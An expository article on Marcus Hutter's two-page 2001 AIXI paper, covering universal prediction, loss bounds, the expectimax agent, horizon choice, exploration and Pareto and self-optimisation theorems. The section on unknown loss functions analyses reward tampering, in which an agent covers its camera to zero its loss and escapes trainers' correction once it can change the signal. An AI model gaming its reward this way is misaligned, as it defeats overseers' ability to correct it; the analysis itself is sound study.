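# Marcus Hutter's "Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments"

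## The paper, its date, and prediction when the probabilities are unknown

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* (2001) is a two-page paper in the theory of artificial intelligence. It defines AIXI, an agent that should do well even in an environment whose probabilities it does not know. An agent is a system that repeatedly acts and receives observations. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory prescribes the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities of all outcomes. The theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff began in 1964 covers unknown probabilities, but only for a passive observer, whose guesses do not affect what comes next. AIXI uses decision theory to plan its actions and Solomonoff's theory to supply the probabilities.

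The paper fills pages 25 and 26 of the proceedings of the fifth European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning (EWRL-5), which met in Utrecht on 5 and 6 October 2001. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards or losses that follow its actions. The paper is short because the organisers asked for abstracts of at most two pages in the workshop's announcement, EWRL-5's *Fifth European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning* (2001). EWRL-5's *Workshop Preliminary Program* (2001) lists Hutter's talk on the Saturday afternoon, in a session headed "Different", right after a talk by Jürgen Schmidhuber on Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter posted the text to the preprint server arXiv in June 2003, so it is often dated 2003. He revised it in September 2004, which explains why the reference list includes a book published at least three years after the workshop.

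Hutter describes the paper on his web page as a summary of a 60-page technical report. That report is almost certainly his 62-page *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which he presented on 5 April 2000 at IDSIA, the Swiss research institute he later joined. The workshop paper therefore came a year and a half after the first statement of AIXI. Hutter also wrote three longer conference papers around this time: *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability and Sequential Decisions* (2000), *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (2001) and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He then gathered the material in a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (copyright 2005, though his reference lists also give 2004), and a survey,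 *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

| Date | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* | The AIXI model and its name, an ordering of agents by intelligence, and the time-bounded version AIXItl |
| December 2000, printed 2001 | *Towards a Universal Theory* | A 13-page account for the European Conference on Machine Learning (ECML) |
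| 2001 | *General Loss Bounds* | Bounds on the losses of a universal predictor, for any bounded loss function (ICML 2001) |
| October 2001 | *Universal Sequential Decisions* | The model in two pages, with losses in place of rewards |
| 2002 | *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies* | The first general optimality theorems for agents of this kind (COLT 2002) |
| January 2003, printed 2007 | *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* | A long survey, at first under the title "A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI" |
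| 2004 or 2005 | *Universal Artificial Intelligence* | A 300-page treatment of prediction, agents and computation, with cash prizes for some of the open problems |

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, in the April report. AIXItl has a maximum program length l and a maximum computing time t per cycle. It runs every program within those limits that has a sufficiently short proof that the program never overestimates its own future reward, then takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program it runs, but each cycle takes time on the order of 2^l · t, which is far too long for direct use.

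### A weighted average of candidates

The two-page paper opens with pure prediction, where the theory is on its firmest ground. The task is to guess the next symbol xₜ of a string x₁…xₜ₋₁. A probability distribution ρ on strings gives, for every finite string, the probability that the sequence begins with it. Predictions are ratios of such numbers:

ρ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = ρ(x₁…xₜ) / ρ(x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Let μ be the true distribution, the one that generates the sequence. It may be deterministic, with probability 1 on a single sequence. A forecaster who had μ could do no better than to use it, but for tomorrow's weather or the price of a share nobody has it. Hutter assumes something weaker: a finite or countable class M of candidate distributions that contains μ somewhere among its members. The forecaster predicts with a weighted average of them all,

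ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ), with the sum over every ν in M,

where the weights w(ν) are positive and add up to 1. This is the Bayes mixture, and w(ν) expresses how strongly the forecaster believes in ν before seeing any data.

No term in the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one of its parts:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ) for every ν in M

Hutter calls ξ universal relative to M because of this property, known as dominance. The factor w(ν) does not depend on the string, so however long the sequence grows, its probability under ξ is at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the true distribution. The convergence theorem and the loss bounds below both depend on this fact.

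An example with two coins shows how the mixture works. Coin A lands heads with probability 3/4 and coin B with probability 1/4, and someone has picked one of them and is tossing it. With equal weights, the mixture's probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. After each toss, a candidate's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the observed symbol, divided by the probability the mixture gave to that symbol. Hutter states this rule in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003). If the first toss is heads, the weight of A becomes 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4, and the probability of heads on the next toss becomes 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. A second head raises the weight of A to 3/4 × 3/4 ÷ 0.625 = 0.9 and the forecast to 0.7. A tail would then return the weight to 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of A and each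 tail divides them by three, so if A is the coin in use, heads outnumber tails in the long run and the forecast approaches 3/4.

### From dominance to convergence

The general theorem replaces this intuition with a bound on the total error. Its proof is short enough to give almost whole.

Take dominance for the true distribution μ, divide, and take logarithms. For every string,

ln [μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ ln [1/w(μ)]

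Averaging the left side over all strings of length n, weighted by their true probabilities, gives the relative entropy Dₙ between μ and ξ, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Dₙ is also at most ln [1/w(μ)]. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so Dₙ is the sum, over the n steps, of the expected relative entropy between μ's and ξ's forecasts of the next symbol.

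One more inequality finishes the argument. At any single step, the squared difference between the two forecasts, added up over the possible symbols, is no greater than their relative entropy. Hence

expected sum of squared errors over n steps ≤ Dₙ ≤ ln [1/w(μ)]

The right side does not contain n, so the total error is finite even over infinitely many forecasts. Since the errors are non-negative, they shrink to zero, and the forecasts of ξ converge to those of μ with probability 1. For the two coins, the limit on the total is ln 2, about 0.69. If coin A is in use, the first toss contributes an error of 0.125 and the second about 0.094 on average, so all later tosses together can add at most about 0.47 on average.

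A finite total also limits how often the forecast can be badly wrong. If the expected sum of squared errors is at most c, then the expected number of steps with an error above ε is at most c/ε². The theorem does not specify when those steps occur, so a forecast can be very accurate for a very long time and then fail.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

So far M could be any countable class. To keep the assumption that μ belongs to M as weak as possible, Hutter follows Solomonoff and Leonid Levin and includes every distribution that a computer could approximate. The candidates in an infinite class cannot all have equal weight, so Hutter gives more weight to simpler ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal machine, a computer able to run any program. Each candidate ν starts with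 weight 2^−K(ν). The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that each marks its own end, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. A distribution whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that needs 20 bits, but no candidate starts at zero. Hutter sees this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Occam's preference for the simplest.

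Strictly, the members of the class are "enumerable semimeasures". Enumerable means that a program can approximate the values from below, getting ever closer without establishing how close it is. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that some probability may be lost, so the values for x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 may add up to less than the value for x. Hutter notes in the April report that, up to a constant factor, the universal prior of a string x is the chance that a universal machine fed with random bits will print something that begins with x. Some random programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing more, so their share of the probability passes to neither continuation. The technical advantage of using enumerable semimeasures is that the mixture of all of them is itself an enumerable semimeasure, whereas the mixture of all computable distributions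 is not computable.

With w(μ) = 2^−K(μ), the limit ln [1/w(μ)] becomes K(μ) · ln 2, so the total expected squared error of the universal prior is at most about 0.69 for each bit in the shortest description of the true distribution. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory* credits this result to Solomonoff's 1978 work and states it with an additive constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. The limit in the April 2000 report is half as large only because Hutter averages the squared differences over the next symbol there instead of adding them. For a source with a 100-bit description, the limit is about 69, and the expected number of steps at which the probability of a given symbol is off by more than 0.1 is below 7,000.

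The bound assumes that μ is in the class M. Hutter argues that this assumption is very weak, since all valid physical theories are computable to any desired accuracy. He also shows that if M lacks μ but contains a distribution whose relative entropy from μ stays below a constant c, the bound still holds with that distribution's weight in place of μ's and c added. Computation is a more serious problem, because nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. A program can approximate it as closely as one likes, but there is no way to fix the accuracy in advance.

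### Acting on a forecast

Forecasts usually serve decisions, and decisions have unequal costs. Let ℓ(x,y) be the loss, between 0 and 1, from predicting y when the true symbol turns out to be x. A Bayes predictor computes the expected loss of each possible prediction under some distribution ρ and chooses the smallest. With the two symbols 0 and 1, let p be the probability that ρ gives to a 1. Predicting 1 has an expected loss of p·ℓ(1,1) + (1−p)·ℓ(0,1), and predicting 0 has p·ℓ(1,0) + (1−p)·ℓ(0,0). If mistakes cost more than correct predictions, the first is smaller exactly when p exceeds the threshold

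γ = [ℓ(0,1) − ℓ(0,0)] / [ℓ(0,1) − ℓ(0,0) + ℓ(1,0) − ℓ(1,1)]

The two-page paper gives this rule, but its two inequality signs are stacked in an order that, read literally, reverses it. The algebra shows that the correct prediction is 1 when p is above γ.

Let 1 stand for rain and for taking an umbrella. If the loss is 0.2 for taking an umbrella needlessly, 1 for getting wet and 0 otherwise, then γ = 0.2/1.2 = 1/6, and a forecaster should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 1/6. In Hutter's own weather example, in the ICML paper, an umbrella has a loss of 0.3 in sunshine and 0.1 in rain, and sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain, so the threshold is 1/4. If every wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and every correct one a loss of 0, the threshold is 1/2 and the total loss is the number of wrong predictions.

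A threshold creates a difficulty that convergence alone does not remove. If the true chance of rain sits exactly at 1/6, the mixture's forecast can approach it and still fall now on one side and now on the other, so its decisions need not converge to anything. Hutter therefore bounds the losses directly. Write L(μ) for the total expected loss, over n steps, of the predictor that uses the true distribution, and L(ξ) for that of the predictor that uses the mixture. Then

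0 ≤ L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ D + √(4·L(μ)·D + D²)

where D is the relative entropy Dₙ from the convergence proof, at most ln [1/w(μ)] and so, for the universal prior, about K(μ) · ln 2.

The extra loss thus grows no faster than the square root of the perfectly informed predictor's loss. For a source with a 100-bit description, when the informed predictor has lost 10,000, the mixture has lost at most about 1,740 more, or 17 per cent. At a loss of 1,000,000 the excess is at most about 16,700, under 2 per cent. The ratio of the two losses tends to 1 as L(μ) grows, and if the informed predictor's total loss is finite, so is the mixture's. Since no predictor has a smaller expected loss than the informed one, the same bound on the mixture's extra loss holds against any other predictor, including one designed for the true source.

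For deterministic sequences, a sharper bound holds, and its proof doesn't need entropy. Suppose we always predict the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. When the prediction is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so every mistake at least halves the probability ξ of the sequence so far. By dominance, that probability can never fall below w(μ). With w(μ) = 2^−K(μ), it can halve at most K(μ) times, so a sequence with a 100-bit program causes at most 100 mistakes. For a finite class of |M| candidates with equal weights, the same argument allows at most log₂ |M| mistakes. Hutter shows that no predictor can guarantee fewer, because some classes force that many.

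These guarantees are weaker for complicated sources than the word "universal" suggests. For a source whose shortest description has a million bits, D may be as large as 693,000. No predictor can lose more than 1 per step, so with D that large, the bound rules out no possible loss during the first 693,000 steps.

The bounds also require the loss function to be known in advance, though it may change from step to step and depend on the history. The predictor's actions must not affect the sequence either. Carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains, so a forecaster can minimise the total loss by minimising each day's loss separately. If an action can alter the probabilities of later symbols, the action with the smallest loss today may lead to heavy losses later.

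## The agent that acts on a universal prior

A chess player's moves affect the opponent's replies, so the player cannot choose well by forecasting those replies as if they were weather. Hutter therefore lets the probabilities depend on the agent's actions. In each cycle t the agent first performs an action yₜ and then receives a percept xₜ, which is whatever the environment sends back. The percept has the probability

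μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, y₁…yₜ)

The probability of a percept may depend on all earlier percepts and actions and on the current action, but not on future actions. Hutter calls such distributions chronological. Multiplying these probabilities over successive cycles gives μ(x₁…xₙ | y₁…yₙ), the probability of a series of percepts given a series of actions. μ assigns no probabilities to the actions, because the agent chooses them.

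### Minimising and averaging in turn

Suppose first that the agent has the true μ and that the interaction lasts n cycles. The loss ℓₜ may depend on the entire history up to cycle t, so the cost of a bad move may arrive much later. The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history, and the best policy is the one with the smallest expected total loss. In cycle t it gives the action yₜ that minimises

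Σ[xₜ] min[yₜ₊₁] Σ[xₜ₊₁] … min[yₙ] Σ[xₙ] (ℓₜ + … + ℓₙ) · μ(x₁…xₙ | y₁…yₙ)

Each square bracket shows the variable that the formula sums or minimises over, and the history before cycle t is fixed. The formula defines AIμ, the agent for a known environment μ. No other policy has a smaller expected loss under μ.

The agent calculates backwards from the last cycle, n. For every history that could precede cycle n, it finds the action with the smallest expected loss. It then averages these smallest losses over the percepts of cycle n−1, picks the best action for that cycle, and repeats this step back to the present. Game programmers call this method expectimax.

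The order of the minimisations and sums reflects what the agent has seen when it acts. Suppose it sees a fair coin land in cycle 1 and must name the side in cycle 2, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer. It can always answer correctly, so its expected loss is 0. If both minimisations came before both sums, the agent would have to choose its answer before seeing the coin, and the expected loss would be 1/2. The opposite mistake is to put the sum over a percept before the minimisation over the action that precedes it. An agent that had to name the side before the toss would then seem to have an expected loss of 0, because its answer could depend on the result.

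The April report gives a second definition of the agent. In each cycle, the agent finds the complete policy with the best expected result given the history so far, takes only the next action from it, and searches again in the following cycle. Hutter shows in a small case that this gives the same actions as the formula, and adds that the general proof is analogous. A policy can specify a separate action for each percept, so choosing a whole policy first and then averaging gives the same result as choosing each action after its percept arrives.

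If μ is computable and the numbers of actions, percepts and cycles are finite, the calculation always ends, though it may be enormous. With two actions and two percepts, there are 4ⁿ possible histories of n cycles, about a million for ten cycles and a trillion for twenty.

### Two special cases, and histories as states

In prediction, μ does not depend on the actions and ℓₜ does not depend on earlier actions, so each action affects only one term of the sum and the formula reduces to the Bayes predictor. This predictor is greedy because it minimises only the next expected loss. Hutter describes a series of chess games in which each cycle is one move and the only credit comes for a win at the end. A greedy agent would play very badly, because almost every move has the same immediate credit. Giving credit for captured pieces would not help much.

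The other familiar case is the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the current action. The last percept is then the state of the environment, and if the loss too depends only on the current step, nothing earlier matters. Let V(t, x) be the smallest expected loss from cycle t to cycle n when the last percept was x. Then

V(t, x) = min[y] Σ[x′] (ℓ(x, y, x′) + V(t+1, x′)) · μ(x′ | x, y)

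with V(n+1, x) = 0. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool of sequential decision theory. It saves a great deal of work, because all histories that end in the same state share one value. With ten states and two actions, each cycle takes 200 products, so ten cycles take 2,000. The full tree for ten cycles has about ten trillion branches.

Hutter gives up this saving. Treating the complete history as the state puts any chronological environment into Bellman's form, but no history ever occurs twice, so he calls the result "pseudo-recursive" and prefers the explicit formula. In return, the agent does not have to assume that the environment's rules stay constant, that the last percept contains all relevant information, or that everything is observable. For example, a lock that opens only if someone turned a key a thousand cycles ago presents no special difficulty.

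In the settings Hutter considers, an agent would rarely receive even the same single percept twice. He takes as typical a lifetime of 2³² cycles (about four billion) and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible action-percept pairs, as for an agent with a video camera. Standard reinforcement learning improves its estimates by revisiting the same or similar states, but Hutter sees no obvious measure of similarity that would suit every environment.

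### When the loss function is unknown

So far the agent has been able to calculate its losses. In many tasks nobody can write down the loss function in advance, so Hutter makes the loss part of the percept. Each percept xₜ consists of an ordinary observation x′ₜ and a number lₜ, and the agent minimises the sum of these numbers. The true distribution μ gives positive probability only to percepts whose number agrees with the real loss. An unknown loss function thus becomes one more unknown fact about the environment. Hutter calls this an easy "solution" but does not explain why he puts the word in quotation marks.

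An obvious objection is that the agent minimises the number it receives, whatever its designers meant the number to measure. Suppose a cleaning robot's loss is the amount of dirt its camera detects. Sweeping keeps the loss at 0.1 per cycle, while covering the camera has a loss of 0.3 in the first cycle and 0 from then on. With more than three cycles left, the formula prescribes covering the camera. The requirement that the number agree with the real loss does not prevent this, because it is an assumption about μ. The assumption is false here if "real loss" means dirt on the floor. If it means the camera's reading, the assumption is true and covering the camera is the correct way to do the task.

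The two-page paper does not discuss the problem. The April report partly answers it when Hutter explains why credit flows only one way. Humans will eventually be the agent's environment, he writes, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". People who control the signal can correct it when it rewards the wrong thing. He also advises trainers to begin with simple tasks and to give positive credit to about half of the outputs, so that the signal carries as much information as possible. All of this works only while the agent has no action that changes the signal directly. If it has one, the formula compares that action with honest work only by the expected sum of the credits the agent receives.

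### From AIμ to AIξ

The last step is to remove the assumption that μ is known. Let M be a class of chronological distributions that contains μ, and average over it as in the case of prediction:

ξ(x₁…xₙ | y₁…yₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ | y₁…yₙ), with the sum over every ν in M

Replacing μ with ξ in the formula for AIμ gives AIξ. This agent is AIXI when ξ mixes the largest class Hutter considers, all enumerable chronological semimeasures, with each semimeasure ν given a weight of about 2^−K(ν).

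The agent learns by changing the candidates' weights after each percept, as each toss did for the two coins, so the formula has no separate learning procedure. The planning tree includes these changes for every percept that might arrive, so the expected loss of an action already includes the value of what the agent would learn from it. Prior knowledge needs no special treatment either, since according to Hutter, trainers can present it in the first percepts in any format that a short program can interpret.

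### What the definition leaves open

Hutter describes AIξ as uniquely defined except for the horizon n and "unimportant details". These details include the universal machine on which K depends and the sets of possible actions and percepts. In his ECML paper, Hutter expects no bias if these sets are large and simple, such as all strings of 2¹⁶ bits. The set of all natural numbers would be ideal, but with infinitely many actions there may be no best action.

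The horizon matters more. If the agent's lifetime is known, n should be the last cycle. It is often unknown, since people tend to run a system longer when it works well. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss of cycle k by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1, which suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability γ. Hutter objects that this only replaces one arbitrary number with another; with γ = 0.99, the agent in effect plans about 100 cycles ahead.

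A weight of k^−α avoids a fixed time scale, because the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. With α = 2, the weight halves between cycles 100 and 141, and also between cycles 1,000 and 1,414. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. He favours a weight of 2^−K(k), which makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

An infinite horizon would remove the need to choose a horizon, but even an agent that knows the true μ can do badly with one. In an example from Hutter's survey, √l consecutive days of work earn l days of holiday, and only holidays bring a reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days should work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it alternated two days of work with four days off, only two-thirds of its days would be holidays. The best initial stretch of work grows with the lifetime, so an agent with an infinite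 lifetime can postpone its holiday forever and receive no reward.

A very distant horizon raises another difficulty, because the convergence results support ξ as an approximation to μ only over stretches that are short compared with the agent's experience so far. Hutter writes that the horizon may hardly matter once it is large and simple to describe, or that it may turn out to be a central problem for any planning system.

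### The version of April 2000

The April report defines the same agent with credits, which it maximises, and without a class M. There Hutter adds up programs:

ξ(x₁…xₙ | y₁…yₙ) = Σ 2^−length(q), with the sum over every program q that outputs x₁…xₙ when given y₁…yₙ

Each program is a deterministic environment, and randomness comes from uncertainty about which program is running. For the largest class M, this sum and the weighted mixture agree up to a constant factor. The sum is itself an enumerable chronological semimeasure, so it is a member of the mixture, and the mixture is always at least a fixed fraction of it. In the other direction, for every member ρ of the class there is a machine, about K(ρ) bits long, that turns random programs into percepts with the probabilities of ρ. Programs that begin with a description of this machine contribute about 2^−K(ρ) · ρ to the sum. Both versions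 therefore have the same kind of convergence bound, but they may choose different actions, because a constant factor can reverse a close comparison.

Exchanging credits for losses can change an agent's behaviour when its environment is modelled by a semimeasure, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. If the probabilities add up to 1 and every credit is 1 minus a loss, the expected total credit over n cycles is n minus the expected total loss, so the policy that maximises one minimises the other. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that no further percept arrives, which amounts to the agent's death. The missing part contributes nothing to the expected total, as if death had a reward of 0. They prove that an AIμ agent with non-negative rewards avoids actions that lead to certain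 immediate death, provided that some alternative has a positive value. With negative rewards, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Losses are negative rewards, so the workshop version has this problem if M contains semimeasures. Suppose one action always incurs a loss of 0.4, while another incurs a loss of 0.6 with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces no percept. The expected losses are 0.4 and 0.3, so an agent that minimises loss takes the second action. If credit is defined as 1 minus the loss, the expected credits are 0.6 and 0.2, so an agent that maximises credit takes the first. Rescaling the second action's probabilities to add up to 1 makes its expected loss 0.6, and both agents then take the first.

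Martin and colleagues also show that the missing probability in AIXI's forecasts shrinks to zero along the sequence of actions it takes. It can remain high for actions AIXI has never tried, so the two versions can continue to differ on those actions.

### An example with two actions

A small example shows how AIξ decides whether to explore. Action A always gives a loss of 0.4. Action B always gives a loss of 0 in a good environment and 1 in a bad one. The agent starts with equal weights on the two environments, and using B once reveals which one it is in.

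With n = 1, A has an expected loss of 0.4 and B of 0.5, so the agent picks A. With n = 2, it can use what it learns in the first cycle. If it tries B first and the loss is 0, it repeats B for a total of 0. If the loss is 1, it switches to A for a total of 1.4. The average is 0.7, compared with an expected loss of 0.8 for using A twice and 0.9 for A followed by B. The agent therefore tries B first, even though B has the higher expected loss in that cycle.

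Now let p be the weight of the bad environment and n any number of cycles. If the agent begins with B, then with probability p it loses 1 and afterwards 0.4 in each of the other n−1 cycles, so its expected loss is

p · (1 + 0.4(n−1)) = p · (0.6 + 0.4n)

Using A throughout costs 0.4n. Waiting before trying B never helps, since each cycle of delay adds 0.4 and saves only 0.4p. The agent thus tries B at once if

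p < 0.4n / (0.6 + 0.4n)

and otherwise never.

| Cycles n | The agent tries B if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.985 |

An agent that starts with p above the threshold never tries B. A gives the same loss in both environments, so using it leaves p unchanged, while the threshold falls as fewer cycles remain. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the agent uses A ten times and loses 4, even if B would have given no loss. A constant factor in the prior can also determine whether the agent tries B. For n = 2, doubling the weight of the bad environment relative to the good one raises p from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent no longer tries B.

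In the ECML paper, Hutter expects most or all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation to vanish with a large enough horizon, a general enough prior, or both. The example partly supports him. For every p below 1, the agent tries B once the horizon n exceeds 1.5 · p/(1−p), but this threshold grows without limit as p approaches 1. If these two environments are the only candidates, weighted in proportion to 2^−K, and the bad one has a program 10 bits shorter, the agent tries B only with more than 1,536 cycles ahead. If the difference is 20 bits, it needs about 1.6 million.

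## The optimality conjecture and the theorems on Pareto optimality and self-optimisation

At the end of the two-page paper, Hutter writes "we risk the conjecture" that AIξ is universally optimal, but the paper contains no theorem about how well AIξ performs. His reasons are that AIξ has no parameters to adjust, that the mixture ξ converges rapidly to μ, and that AIμ, the agent that knows μ, is optimal. He also expects no other agent to approach AIμ faster, because in prediction no method does much better than the one based on ξ.

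Hutter calls an agent universal if its design does not depend on μ and it can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. He calls it universally optimal if, in addition, no program can solve or learn significantly faster. Speed means the number of interaction cycles, so AIξ's uncomputability does not count against it. Hutter leaves "learnable" and "significantly" undefined, so the conjecture is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

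The April 2000 report makes the same argument but ends more boldly, with "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal" followed by "This is our main claim." Hutter used the same words that December. The workshop version sounds more cautious, but the 2007 survey returns to "main claim", so the softer wording probably does not reflect a change of mind. He admitted from the start that the claim was hard to state precisely, writing in April, "We cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove."

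In one sense AIξ is optimal by definition, since it maximises expected reward under ξ. In the survey, Hutter compares this with the standard Bayesian solution for slot machines with unknown odds, which many people call optimal for the same reason. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior, although others may collect more in a particular environment. The conjecture goes further because it concerns rewards in the true environment μ.

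### Forecasts for actions the agent does not take

ξ converges to μ only along the actions the agent actually takes. The proof from dominance treats the actions as given, so it bounds the forecasting errors only for a single sequence of actions and percepts. To choose well, the agent also needs good forecasts for the actions it rejects. Hutter pointed out this gap in the April report and repeated in December that convergence does not guarantee that AIξ's actions approach those of AIμ.

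In the earlier example with two actions, an agent that starts with a weight of 0.9 on the bad environment and has ten cycles to go never tries B. It correctly forecasts A's constant loss of 0.4 every time, so its total forecasting error is zero. But it learns nothing about B, and in the good environment its total loss is 4 higher than AIμ's.

In April, Hutter proposed a condition that would close the gap. He calls an environment uniform if the forecasting error for any alternative action is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. He states that the share of seriously wrong decisions tends to zero in uniform environments when the horizon is bounded, but adds that some relevant environments are not uniform. The good environment above is not uniform, because the error is zero for A and positive for B.

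In December Hutter drew confidence from prediction, where good loss bounds hold despite a similar gap. The comparison gives limited support because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so each wrong guess improves its next forecast, while an agent may never see the result of the action it should have taken.

### Heaven and hell, and one correct answer among N

The April report also contains two examples that rule out any close analogue of the loss bound for prediction. In the first, the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and only its choice in the first cycle matters. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 in every cycle, and the other to "hell", where it is always 0. Action 1 leads to heaven in environment μ₁, and action 0 does in μ₀.

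An agent that knows its environment collects a total reward of n over n cycles. An agent that doesn't know it, and picks action 1 with probability q, expects q·n in μ₁ and (1−q)·n in μ₀. These two values add up to n, so the agent falls short by n/2 or more in at least one environment. This shortfall grows in proportion to n, and later learning can't reduce it. In prediction, the extra loss grows only with the square root of the informed predictor's loss.

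This does not refute the conjecture, because a task can't be called learnable if the agent has to make its only important decision before it has any information. Hutter therefore proposes a more lenient measure, which counts the cycles in which AIμ, given the history AIξ has produced, would have acted differently. He proposes to call AIξ asymptotically optimal if the share of such cycles tends to zero as the horizon grows, and claims that this holds for every environment "of relevance". By this measure, choosing hell counts as only one mistake, because all later actions are equally good, even though the agent receives no reward there.

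In the other example there are N possible answers, and the environment gives a reward of 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. Each wrong try rules out only one answer, so for any order an agent follows, there is an environment in which it makes N−1 wrong tries first. Specifying the right answer takes about log₂ N bits, so the number of errors can be close to 2^K(μ). A universal predictor makes at most K(μ) mistakes on a deterministic sequence. With a 20-bit description, the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, while the agent can make about a million.

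Hutter expects, by analogy with prediction, that no agent approaches AIμ faster than AIξ does. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the halving argument for prediction doesn't carry over to agents. A predictor written for the true sequence makes at most K(μ) fewer mistakes than the universal predictor, but an agent with the right answer built in can make nearly 2^K(μ) fewer than AIξ. The conjecture is plausible only if it excludes such tailor-made agents, and Hutter does say that no unbiased agent could have a better bound in terms of K(μ) alone.

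He adds that an exponential bound can still be useful once the agent has received enough information. If the first percepts reveal all but three bits of the answer, about eight tries are enough. The April report uses a similar argument to show that AIξ can learn from a teacher.

### Pareto optimality

Since no agent can do well in every environment, Hutter's 2002 paper compares AIξ with other policies over the whole class M. Let V(π, ν) be the value of policy π in environment ν, meaning its expected total reward over n cycles, and let V*(ν) be the highest value that any policy has there. The proofs rest on one simple property, which Hutter calls linearity:

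V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), with the sum over every ν in M

A policy's value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and the probabilities under ξ are weighted averages of those under the environments in M. The policy's value under ξ is therefore the same weighted average of its values in those environments. AIξ is defined as the policy that maximises this average.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of M and better in at least one. If some policy π improved on AIξ in this way, π would also have a higher value under ξ, because that value is the weighted sum of a policy's values in the environments of M, and every weight is positive. But AIξ has the maximum value under ξ, so no such π exists. AIξ is therefore Pareto-optimal for every class M, including the class that defines AIXI.

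The proof needs almost no assumptions, and the result is correspondingly weak. In the heaven-and-hell pair, every policy is Pareto-optimal because any gain in one environment comes with an equal loss in the other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is also Pareto-optimal for the class of all computable environments. In 2002 Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, then turned to a more demanding condition.

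A rival policy might do slightly worse than AIξ in a few environments and much better in many others. Balanced Pareto optimality limits such trades. For any policy π,

Σ w(ν) · [V(AIξ, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0

so the weighted gains of π can never exceed its weighted losses. If π does worse in only one environment λ, by an amount d, its gain in another environment η is at most d · w(λ)/w(η). With weights of 2^−K, this limit is about a thousand times d if η needs ten more bits than λ, and about a thousandth of d if η needs ten fewer.

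In the two-action example with n = 13 and weights of 0.9 for the bad environment and 0.1 for the good one, AIξ uses A throughout and loses 5.2 in either environment. A policy that tries B once and then keeps the better action loses 0 in the good environment and 5.8 in the bad one. It does 5.2 better than AIξ in the good environment and only 0.6 worse in the bad one, but its weighted gain of 0.52 is smaller than its weighted loss of 0.54. Whether AIξ's choice is sensible therefore depends on whether 0.9 is a sensible weight for the bad environment. The theorem holds for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer this one.

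### Self-optimisation

A policy is self-optimising for M if its average value per cycle approaches the best possible average as n grows, whichever environment in M is the true one. Some classes, such as the heaven-and-hell pair, have no self-optimising policy. In the main theorem of the 2002 paper, Hutter proves that AIξ is self-optimising for every class that has such a policy.

Let π be any rival policy, and let Δ(ν) = V*(ν) − V(π, ν) be its shortfall in ν. Then

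w(μ) · [V*(μ) − V(AIξ, μ)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(AIξ, ν)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · Δ(ν)

The inequality on the left holds because no shortfall is negative, so a single term cannot exceed the whole sum. The one on the right holds because AIξ has the largest weighted sum of values, and hence the smallest weighted sum of shortfalls. Dividing by w(μ) gives the value difference bound:

V*(μ) − V(AIξ, μ) ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ w(ν) · Δ(ν)

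If π is self-optimising, each Δ(ν)/n tends to zero, so we divide both sides by n. When M is infinite, the shortfalls may shrink at different speeds, but finitely many environments have almost all the weight. The others contribute at most their small total weight, because an average shortfall cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The right side therefore tends to zero, and so does AIξ's average shortfall.

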